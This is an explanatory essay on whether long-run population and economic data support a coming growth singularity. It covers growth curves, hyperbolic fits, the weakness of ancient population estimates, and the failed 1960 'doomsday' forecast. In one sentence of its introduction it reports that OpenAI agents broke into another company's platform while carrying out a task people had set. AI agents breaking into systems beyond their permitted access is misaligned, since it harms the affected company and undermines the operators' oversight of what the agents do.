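# Does AI continue a long acceleration of growth? What historical data show about a coming singularity

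## Growth curves and the two kinds of asymptote

World population and economic output have grown for at least twelve thousand years, very slowly for most of that time. Economists measure total output as gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, to $74 trillion, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

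Some people infer from this record that if growth has tended to speed up as the economy got larger, it may speed up again, perhaps to the point where the curve turns vertical. They most often name AI as the cause. Roodman, who did this work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls AI "the most plausible channel" for another economic explosion. Others think that point has already come. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, pointing out that the OpenAI agents that had just broken into another company's platform were still working on a task people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

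The historical argument is about the shape of a curve. If one knows which shapes are possible, this is easier to check than the claims in that exchange about what AI systems can do and who controls them.

### Five curves

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, not the absolute amount. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. The simplest way to tell growth curves apart is by how their doubling times change.

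Linear growth adds the same amount every year. A village of 100 that gains ten people a year reaches 200 in ten years but needs twenty more years to reach 400, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays the same.

In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so doublings come faster and faster. In the milder form, double-exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially. The doubling times eventually shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of that series has no limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time, and the quantity is still finite on any given date. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI that improves AI might follow a path like this. In the faster form, hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional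 to a positive power of the quantity's size. Each doubling is then shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit in before a fixed date. For example, if the factor is one half and the first doubling takes 50 years, the rest take 25, 12.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 100 years.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, begins almost exponentially and slows as it nears a ceiling. Its doubling time is steady at first and then lengthens, until the quantity passes half the ceiling and can no longer double.

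An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches ever more closely. The hyperbolic curve has a vertical asymptote at the date when it goes to infinity, called the finite-time singularity. The logistic curve has a horizontal asymptote, a plateau that it approaches but does not pass. Linear, exponential and double-exponential growth have neither kind. They eventually pass every level, but they don't reach infinity at any finite date.

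### The growth equation

One equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

In the equation dy/dt = s · y^(1+B), y is the size of the economy or population, t is time, s is a constant, and B is the scale exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s · y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is s at every size, and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows at a higher rate, and growth is hyperbolic. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population in 1960, and their curve reached infinity in 2026.

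The solution, which Roodman sets out in a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is the starting size. When B is positive, the bracket shrinks at a steady pace as time passes. Because the exponent outside is negative, y grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero. That happens at time y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Since s · y₀^B is simply the growth rate at the start, the formula reduces to something one can do in one's head:

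time to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

If B is 0, an economy that starts out growing at 1% a year doubles every 69 years forever. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles each time the economy does, so the first three doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the economy reaches infinite size after 1/(1 × 0.01) = 100 years. If B is 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of only about 1.41 with each doubling. The first two doublings then take about 59 and 41 years, and the economy reaches infinite size after 200 years.

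The formula holds at every point along the curve, which shows how much of a hyperbola's growth comes near the end. With B = 1, once the economy is 30 times its original size, it is growing at 30% a year, about ten times the rate of recent decades, and only 3.3 years remain before the asymptote.

The table gives the first three doublings of each kind of curve, all starting at 1% a year.

| Curve | First three doublings (years) | Where it leads |
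|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100, 200, 400 | No limit, ever slower in percentage terms |
| Exponential (B = 0) | 69, 69, 69 | No limit, no singularity |
| Double-exponential, with the growth rate itself rising 1% a year | 53, 34, 26 | No limit, no singularity |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.5 | 59, 41, 29 | Infinity at year 200 |
| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 50, 25, 12.5 | Infinity at year 100 |
| Logistic, ceiling at ten times the starting size | 73, 88, 161 | Plateau, no fourth doubling |

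The first three doublings in the double-exponential row come within a few years of those in the row for B = 0.5, so the two curves would be hard to tell apart with rough data. Yet at year 200 the double-exponential economy is about 600 times its starting size, while the hyperbolic one is infinite. Ord points out more generally that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without a strong assumption about the form of the equation. An observed acceleration is evidence that growth is superexponential, but predicting the date of a singularity requires a further assumption.

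### Why the bend always seems to be happening now

On a chart with a linear scale, exponential growth looks like a long flat line followed by a sudden climb. The scale creates the apparent start of the climb, though many people read it as an event.

If a quantity grows at 1% a year for a thousand years and is plotted on a linear scale that just fits the final value, the last doubling takes 69 years and fills the top half of the chart. The doubling before that fills the next quarter. For the first 540 years, the line stays in the bottom 1% of the chart, where it is hard to distinguish from zero. If the chart ends two centuries earlier and is rescaled to fit, the curve looks almost the same, but the bend appears two centuries earlier, in a period that looked flat on the first chart.

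The writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that the moment when exponential growth seems to shoot up to infinity will always be "just about now". Someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have found the singularity in 1800. Altman described the curve of progress similarly in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He also declared in the essay that "the takeoff has started".

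Kelly's target was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere but argued that its effects differ along the way. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only some thousands of scientists cared. A decade later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic chart but had far larger consequences. This reply is fair as far as it goes, but it makes the important threshold the level at which a technology starts to change daily life, and nobody can find that level by looking for a bend in the curve.

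A hyperbola also looks flat and then steep, so the bend is not evidence against hyperbolic growth either. The date when an exponential seems to take off depends on where the chart ends, whereas a hyperbola has a vertical asymptote at a fixed date. To see which curve the data follow, one has to change the axes.

### Logarithmic and inverse plots

On a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as tall as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, without the false bend. Linear and logistic growth curve towards the horizontal. Superexponential growth still bends upward, and this bend is real because it does not depend on where the chart ends. When Roodman plots GWP since 10,000 BCE this way, even the best straight line fits the data poorly, which shows that world output has not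 followed a single exponential.

A hyperbola becomes a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic and time is counted backwards from the singularity, so that 1,000, 100 and 10 years before it are equally spaced. When Roodman counts back from 2047, the points for gross world product fall close to a line.

Whoever draws this kind of chart must first choose the zero date, and the line will head for infinity at whatever date they choose. The zero date can never appear on the chart, because the axis runs through 1 year before it, 0.1 years before, 0.01 years before, and so on. The blogger Kevin Drum once extended one of Kurzweil's charts, which counted back from the present, and found that the singularity was due immediately. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". In his view, a straight line can be projected forward only if time is on a linear scale and the technologies behind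 the trend will not saturate. Roodman's date of 2047 is better supported than Drum's "now" because it comes from a separate statistical fit, but the straightness of the line is not independent proof of the date.

Plotting 1/y against ordinary time avoids having to choose. With B = 1, the inverse falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. In the worked example, it falls from 1 to 0.5 at year 50 and 0.25 at year 75, and a line through those points reaches zero at year 100. The inverse of an exponential flattens out toward zero but never reaches it, while the inverse of a logistic curve levels off above zero.

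The method gives a straight line only when B is exactly 1 (for B = 0.5, one would have to plot 1 divided by the square root of y). It also magnifies the smallest values, so for a growing population the earliest figures take up most of the page. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) uses such plots to argue that growth followed simple hyperbolas with no takeoff around 1800. But in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted world population the same way and found a line that becomes about four times steeper near 1700. After 2000 the points turn up and away from zero, which means that population growth has fallen below the hyperbolic path.

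### The early part of an S-curve

A logistic curve follows the equation dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below it. While y is a small fraction of K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Suppose a logistic curve and an exponential both start at 1 with an r of 1%, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100. When the exponential reaches 2, the logistic curve is at 1.98. When the exponential reaches 8, the logistic curve is at about 7.5, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. The gap then widens, with the logistic curve at 39 when the exponential reaches 64, and at 91 when the exponential reaches 1,024.

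The physicist Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that all natural processes that start out exponentially turn out to be S-curves, so runaway growth is impossible. Even if he is right, his argument is little help in predicting when growth will slow, because early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows this with a logistic model, where the range of plausible ceilings is extremely wide without late observations.

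AI itself provides a recent example. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time, and had found exponential growth since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the results for 15 leading models and put its inflection point, where growth begins to slow in absolute terms, in June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's, but they noted that the comparison was unfair because METR had fitted the logarithm of the time horizon and they had fitted the time horizon itself. They offered a plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. A logistic curve has reached half its ceiling at its inflection point, so theirs allows at most one more doubling after that date. In November 2026, Kinniment,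 Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and that those skills were getting harder to measure. Rapid improvement alone does not show whether time horizons have passed the fitted curve's ceiling. If the true ceiling were much higher, the results for those 15 models would have looked just as exponential.

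### What an infinite answer means

Almost nobody expects output, or anything else, to become literally infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models does. The origin of the word "singularity" is disputed. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took it from mathematics, where it applies when a growth rate goes to infinity. Kurzweil instead compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past and where nothing is infinite.

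In a model of growth, a singularity marks a date before which the model must fail. Some factor that was once small enough to ignore has to become important by then. Roodman suggests that one such factor is the time it takes for inventions to be adopted. The model's calculus treats innovation as an infinite number of infinitely small steps that spread around the world at once. With any fixed delay, the model's values become enormous but stay finite. The depletion of natural resources is another candidate, and when Roodman adds it to a simulated economy, the explosion turns into a collapse.

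A model that must eventually fail can still be accurate for a long time. Suppose the equation for the earlier B = 1 economy holds until year 99 and then breaks down completely. By then output has grown a hundredfold, whereas steady 1% growth would have multiplied it by 2.7. Someone who rejected the model because it predicts infinite output in year 100 would have missed nearly all of that growth, though trusting it for that final year would have led to an unlimited error.

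## How output and population in the distant past are estimated

Nobody counted the world's population in 10,000 BCE or measured its output. The argument that growth has followed a hyperbola relies partly on growth rates from that era of a few hundredths of a percent a year. Modern researchers derive those rates from population estimates for a handful of dates, so the accuracy of the curve depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

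### Building the series

Gross world product is population multiplied by average output per person, which economists also treat as average income. Statisticians now measure both population and income, but for the distant past, researchers estimate the population, choose a plausible average income, and multiply the two.

For population before 10,000 BCE, Roodman uses figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Deevey multiplied an assumed population density by an assumed inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres, which gave one million people. From 10,000 BCE to 1400, Roodman relies mainly on the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For later years he uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, who reconstructed population and output for most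 of the world's countries, followed by United Nations data.

Roodman's income series starts at $400 a year, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. Roodman then uses Maddison's income estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, with some later revisions for Western Europe. Maddison's estimates are more frequent after 1500 and annual from 1950.

The table shows selected dates from the series, with the average growth rate since the previous date.

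| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | GWP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 0.04 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.17 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.31 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.5 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.9 |

Between 10,000 BCE and year 1, estimated gross world product (GWP) rises 49-fold, population 42-fold, and income per person only 17%. The ancient part of the GWP series is therefore little more than a population series converted into dollars, and any error in the population estimates carries over to GWP.

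The income figures also have problems, because Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population between Maddison's early dates. He acknowledges that this assumption can be wrong over short periods. Average income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, because the survivors had more land each. But in his series, average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, only because population fell.

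The economist Bradford DeLong (1998) instead inferred ancient incomes from population growth. He used a relationship that held from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. Roodman objects that this relationship comes from an era when economies were escaping subsistence, and that DeLong applies it to an era when they were not. DeLong's method implies that income rose by 22% in the first millennium and by another 4% by 1500, whereas Maddison later estimated a 3% fall followed by a 25% rise. DeLong also offered a version with an extra quadrupling of output after 1800, to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves this out because goods also improved before 1800 and nobody can say by how much.

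These disagreements do limited damage, because average income could not have stayed far below subsistence for long. Population has no such floor.

### Where the population figures come from

Researchers can estimate an ancient population from genes, archaeological remains or educated guesswork. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six datasets of world population and found that all rest on guesswork. At best, this means adding up specialists' regional estimates and adjusting them for stated reasons, and at worst, choosing numbers to suit a story. McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today.

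McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and he and Jones were frank about their methods. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky", they wrote. "Well, not often." They gave figures for Germany before the late Middle Ages and for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, although they said there was almost nothing to base them on.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) examined how McEvedy and Jones estimated past populations. He found that they sometimes worked backwards from the first census, but seldom with the records of births and deaths that would make this reliable. For Burma they cited one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their estimates begin in 400 BCE. They also assigned the same growth rate to places they thought were similar.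 For 35% of countries, population grows by an identical percentage between the years 1 and 1000. Elsewhere they seem to have judged how many people a given kind of economy could support. Anyone who uses their population figures to measure economic development is therefore partly measuring McEvedy and Jones's own opinion of the economy.

Their figure for year 1 matters most for the question of acceleration. They preferred a lower number than earlier researchers had because it fitted better on "the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed described human population. The demographers John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr called this "a dangerous circularity". The criticism seems right, because a data point chosen to suit a curve cannot then be evidence for the curve's shape.

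The population totals in other datasets agree fairly well with those of McEvedy and Jones, and Roodman finds that they rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap. But most of the later researchers copied or adjusted the earlier figures, and DeLong warned that close agreement did not make the estimates correct, "just that they are the same". Maddison used McEvedy and Jones "to fill holes", and by Guinnane's count he had changed only 23% of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. According to Newberry, HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers rely on, is essentially McEvedy and Jones with better recent data. The economist Charles Jones took the population figures for *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) from Michael Kremer, who had taken most of his from McEvedy and Jones. DeLong used Kremer's figures too, and AI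 Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a page written to inform forecasts about AI, uses DeLong's output series, which its compilers say they had not analysed in depth.

Kremer's series is the best known in this debate. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he argued that for most of history the population's growth rate was proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of 1. He accepted that the figures contained errors but saw "little doubt" that growth had sped up.

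Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, later examined the sources of these numbers in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. That period covers four-fifths of the past twelve thousand years. Kremer's table gives seven population figures for it, rising from 4 million to 100 million, and on a chart they look like seven observations. Garfinkel described most premodern growth data as extremely unreliable. He found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend, and thought a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution was at least as consistent with the evidence.

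### Evidence from radiocarbon and genes

Archaeologists can estimate past populations without copying older estimates. More people leave more bones, hearths and tools, so the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each century in a region should rise and fall with its population. Garfinkel examined several datasets of this kind that he believed economists had not used. They often show bursts of rapid growth at different times in different regions, and he judged the best-grounded ones to be at least weak evidence against hyperbolic growth.

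Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Garfinkel's work, did not trust the radiocarbon counts. His main worry was that they might fail when they are most needed, because when people change how they live and what they make, the amount of debris each person leaves also changes. A village that takes up pottery and permanent houses could seem to have grown even if its population had not. Newberry adds that some deposits vanish over time, which makes older populations look smaller than they were. Christiano also noticed that the papers Garfinkel cited linked each burst to the start of intensive farming in that region, and he wondered whether archaeologists had dated the start of intensive farming by looking for the burst. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible. He estimated about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are close to useless for choosing between the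 two accounts of growth.

Genetic estimates use the ages of mutations in people alive today. A period that produced many surviving mutations probably had a large or growing population. Newberry considers the method too crude for estimating world totals. Its results can also be misread, because they reflect the number of ancestors of living people rather than everyone alive at the time. Alternative estimates for very early dates can be weak. Roodman cites a 1984 estimate that put the human population between 500,000 and one million years ago at 0.5 million, although multiplying the density and area it was based on gives 9.65 million. When Roodman asked the scientist who made the estimate about it, the scientist readily assumed that his paper contained an error.

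### How much depends on year 1

McEvedy and Jones estimate that the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Those figures imply that population grew 0.038% a year before year 1 and 0.061% a year from then to 1500. The doubling time falls from about 1,850 years to about 1,130, which looks like the acceleration that hyperbolic growth requires.

Christiano pointed out that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for year 1 would invalidate this comparison, and that the real error could easily be larger. If the true population in year 1 was 255 million, growth was 0.042% a year before then and 0.034% after, so the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is well within HYDE's stated uncertainty, which is plus or minus 75% for year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

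A US Census Bureau list of published estimates ranges from 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) to 400 million people for year 1, and from 425 to 540 million for 1500. The table keeps McEvedy and Jones's figure of 4 million for 10,000 BCE and varies the other two figures.

| Assumption | Year 1 (millions) | 1500 (millions) | Growth before year 1 (% a year) | Growth from year 1 to 1500 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
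| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 425 | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| Year 1 higher by half | 255 | 425 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Figures of the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben | 255 | 460 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Highest published figures | 400 | 540 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| Lowest for year 1, highest for 1500 | 170 | 540 | 0.038 | 0.077 |

Depending on the row, the growth rate doubled after year 1, held steady or fell by more than half. The starting point is also uncertain. The same list puts the population in 10,000 BCE at 1 to 10 million. With 170 million people in year 1, the earlier growth rate is 0.051% a year if the population started at 1 million and 0.028% if it started at 10 million.

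None of this shows that 255 million is right. Biraben's method was no more rigorous than McEvedy and Jones's. He collected published figures, drew a curve through them "and extended it into the past", and Newberry ranks his dataset below theirs. But McEvedy and Jones's reason for choosing a low number is also weak. A strict exponential from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 425 million in 1500 would pass through about 231 million in year 1. Their 170 million is well below that, and the apparent acceleration comes entirely from the gap.

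The end date also matters. McEvedy and Jones estimate the population in 1700 at 610 million. If the comparison ends in 1700 instead of 1500, growth after year 1 is 0.051% a year even with the higher starting figure, slightly faster than the 0.042% before year 1. This mild acceleration depends on the years from 1500 to 1700, when the modern rise may already have begun.

Even at face value, the figures do not show a smooth acceleration. Kremer's table implies population growth of 0.12% a year in the last millennium BCE, 0.04% in the first millennium CE and 0.09% from 1000 to 1500. Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to the population figures up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5 for the scale exponent, which includes both exponential and hyperbolic growth.

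### England before and after 1600

The pre-industrial world is often described as stable, as when the French demographic institute INED refers to "periods of long-term stability" in its graph of world population. England is a good place to test this because its records are unusually full. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked backwards from the 1841 census, using estimates of births, deaths and, more speculatively, migration, to calculate the population for every year back to 1541. Guinnane considers this an example of proper reconstruction. Historians still dispute some of the results, which they can do because Wrigley and Schofield published clear methods and real evidence.

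Records of wages in England also go back a long way, but wages are a poor guide to progress. When plague kills a large share of the workers, each survivor has more land to work and can earn more, even without any new inventions. When the population recovers, wages fall again. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, allowed for these effects to estimate productivity, or how much a given amount of land and labour could produce. They found no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600. Productivity then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

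English productivity was stable before 1600, but living standards swung widely with the plague. Bouscasse and colleagues found that population growth pulled wages back toward their long-run level only weakly, so wages could stay away from it for long periods. France looks similar. In the income series that Roodman uses, French income per person rose 26% between 1300 and 1400, a period that includes the Black Death. It then dipped and recovered, and in 1820 it was within 1% of its 1400 level.

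The 1600 start date seems fairly solid, but the rate of growth afterwards is less certain. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), a post on an economics blog, gave productivity growth of 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810. Another draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* had 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. Over two centuries, growth of 2% a decade raises productivity by about half, while 4% more than doubles it. Each draft has no growth before 1600 and a further acceleration in the late eighteenth or early nineteenth century.

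Three and a half centuries without measured productivity growth in medieval England probably do not rule out a steadily accelerating curve, because such a curve requires very little growth at that stage. In Kremer's simplest model, where technology limits population and land receives a third of output, population growth of 0.061% a year needs productivity growth of only 0.02% a year, or about 7% over 350 years. The estimates are probably too imprecise to detect growth this slow, since those for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries changed by ten times that annual rate between drafts. England was also one small country, and a world trend could have continued while its productivity stayed flat.

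The English evidence, which bears more directly on the period after 1600, shows that sustained growth in England began well before the steam engine and the factory. Much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution came from production depending less on land, which had limited total output, rather than from faster productivity growth. Output can therefore accelerate without an equal acceleration in technology.

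### What survives the errors

The jump in growth after 1700 is too large for bad data to explain. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 0.1% a year between years 1 and 1700 and by 1.65% a year from 1700 to 2019. Even with population figures at the limits of HYDE's error ranges, with 75% fewer people in year 1 and 25% more in 1700, the rates would be 0.19% and 1.58%, still an eightfold increase.

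Simple arithmetic shows that growth was also slower before farming than after it. At the 0.038% a year that McEvedy and Jones's figures imply for 10,000 BCE to year 1, two people would become 4 million in less than 39,000 years. Humans had existed for much longer than that by 10,000 BCE, so their average growth rate must have been far lower. Newberry cites independent evidence that growth sped up around the start of farming, including archaeological signs of higher birth rates afterward and a genetic study that found a fivefold increase in population growth. Hunter-gatherer numbers almost certainly rose and fell, but nobody has reliable figures for how much.

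Nobody can say with confidence whether growth between the spread of farming and about 1500 sped up, held steady or came in regional bursts. Garfinkel and Christiano disagree about which of these to expect, but Christiano provisionally accepted that the figure for year 1 is too uncertain to settle the question. The shape of the curve after 1500 is clearer but still approximate, since most countries had no census until the nineteenth century or later. Garfinkel recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

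## Fitting a single accelerating curve to history

Although the early figures are rough, several researchers have fitted one equation to the whole record and extended it into the future. The best-known attempt used population and dated the singularity to 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. A later, more rigorous attempt used gross world product (GWP) and gave 2047.

### The doomsday equation

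In November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, published *Doomsday*, an article in *Science* on population growth. It begins with the simplest case, in which births minus deaths per person stay constant and the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows growth, as in the logistic curve, which works reasonably well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

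The three researchers argued that people might be different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot cooperate compete for food and space, so each extra animal makes life harder for the rest. People can form coalitions. In the language of game theory, a fully cooperating population is like a single player whose only opponent is nature, and a larger coalition may play better. The growth rate should then rise with population:

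growth rate = a · N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and a and k are constants to estimate from data. This is the growth equation from the first section, with the scale exponent B equal to 1/k.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. Their best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

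where t is the year. A k of 0.99 means a B of about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but the stated margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day had no scientific meaning. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explained that 13 November was the lead author's birthday and called the date "a joke". Roodman suspects that the three researchers chose the date informally and then fitted the other two numbers around it.

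They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation and the population figures of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This assumes that Charlemagne would have chosen the same equation. They added that their own forecast extended the record by only 4%. That is true in years, but on their curve the population doubles fewer than five times between year 1 and 1958, then infinitely many times in the 69 years left before doomsday.

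How seriously they meant the forecast is disputed. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They also proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek and that its lead author expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population in check. The original article supports this reading, since it makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before. But the equation includes no such limits, so its failure still shows that population growth did not keep depending on population size in the same way.

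### When population left the curve

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts the world's population at 8.30 billion in July 2026, growing 0.83% a year. The table compares the 1960 curve with the actual figures. Those up to 2010 are from the series Roodman uses, and those for 2025 are from the UN.

| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth on the curve (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
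|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53 | 0.8 |

For the first decade or so, the population grew faster than the curve. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak to 1963, and Roodman dates it to 1968. The rate then fell as birth rates dropped, and by about 1974 it was below the rate the curve required. But the population was by then so far above the curve that it stayed above it until about 1993. In 1990 it was still 5% higher than forecast, even though its growth rate had been too low for more than fifteen years.

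Growth rates are therefore the better test. When B is close to 1, the time left until the curve reaches infinity is roughly 1 divided by the growth rate. That was about 48 years at the 1968 rate of 2.1%, and it is about 120 years at today's 0.83%. On a true hyperbola, the time left would have shrunk by one year every year.

The curve also underestimates the population in year 1, giving 95 million people, whereas published estimates start at about 170 million. The population therefore grew less between year 1 and 1960 than a single hyperbola requires, which suggests that one curve does not fit even the period before birth rates fell.

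### Yakovenko's four stages

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the population record with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and concluded that growth had gone through four stages.

Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. If it had continued that way, there would be about 0.2 billion people today. From then until about 1700, growth was slowly superexponential. One equation covers both periods:

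growth rate = (1/T) · (1 + N/M)

In the fit, T is 2,800 years and M is 390 million people. Growth is nearly exponential while the population is far below M, because the second term has little effect, and becomes nearly hyperbolic once the population is far above M and that term dominates. The curve does not reach infinity until the year 3130, and it gives a current population of only 0.8 billion.

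The third stage begins around 1693, where the line on Yakovenko's inverse plot steepens. The same equation fits the period from 1700 to 2000, but with T at 593 years and M at 443 million. From about 1800 the fitted curve is almost a pure hyperbola, with its singularity in 2030. Yakovenko links the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population over those three centuries, and he treats population growth and fuel use as driving each other.

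The date of 2030 comes from three centuries of data, and the previous 11,700 years follow a different curve, so it supports the 1960 forecast less than it seems to. The same fit made in 1690 would have put the singularity 1,100 years later.

To describe the fourth stage, the slowdown after 2000, Yakovenko changed the formula so that it stays finite. In its simplest form it is

N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

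Long before 2030, the 32² has almost no effect and the curve is nearly a hyperbola. Close to 2030 it dominates, and the modelled population peaks that year at 8.23 billion, then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. He explains the peak by arguing that hyperbolic growth speeds up until it changes society within a single human lifetime, and cannot get much faster than that. But the 32 years come from the fit, and he notes only afterwards that twice 32 is about the length of a life.

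The population has already passed the predicted peak, at least on UN figures. The World Bank figures he used run slightly lower, at 8.06 billion for 2023. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives the current increase as 69 million a year. Three years of growth at that rate would bring the World Bank total to about 8.27 billion in mid-2026, which is also above the peak. The excess is only about 1%, but the growth rate is further off. The formula implies about 0.34% a year by now, and the actual rate is more than twice that.

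The United Nations (2024) also expects a peak, but at about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko replies that the UN has been moving its peak closer, and that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. The UN has cut its forecast for 2100 by 6% in a decade, but a revision of that size still leaves the two forecasts half a century and two billion people apart. In February 2026 his web page about the work was still titled *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*.

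The peak falls in 2030 because the formula is symmetrical around the singularity date. A different formula would give a different result. The physicist Sergei Kapitza, for example, had earlier modified the hyperbola so that population levels off. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's formula because it requires the yearly increase in population to peak at the singularity date, and that increase had already peaked by about 2000. This is a good reason to reject the formula, but it is not a reason to expect a steep fall in population rather than some other outcome.

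### Adding random shocks

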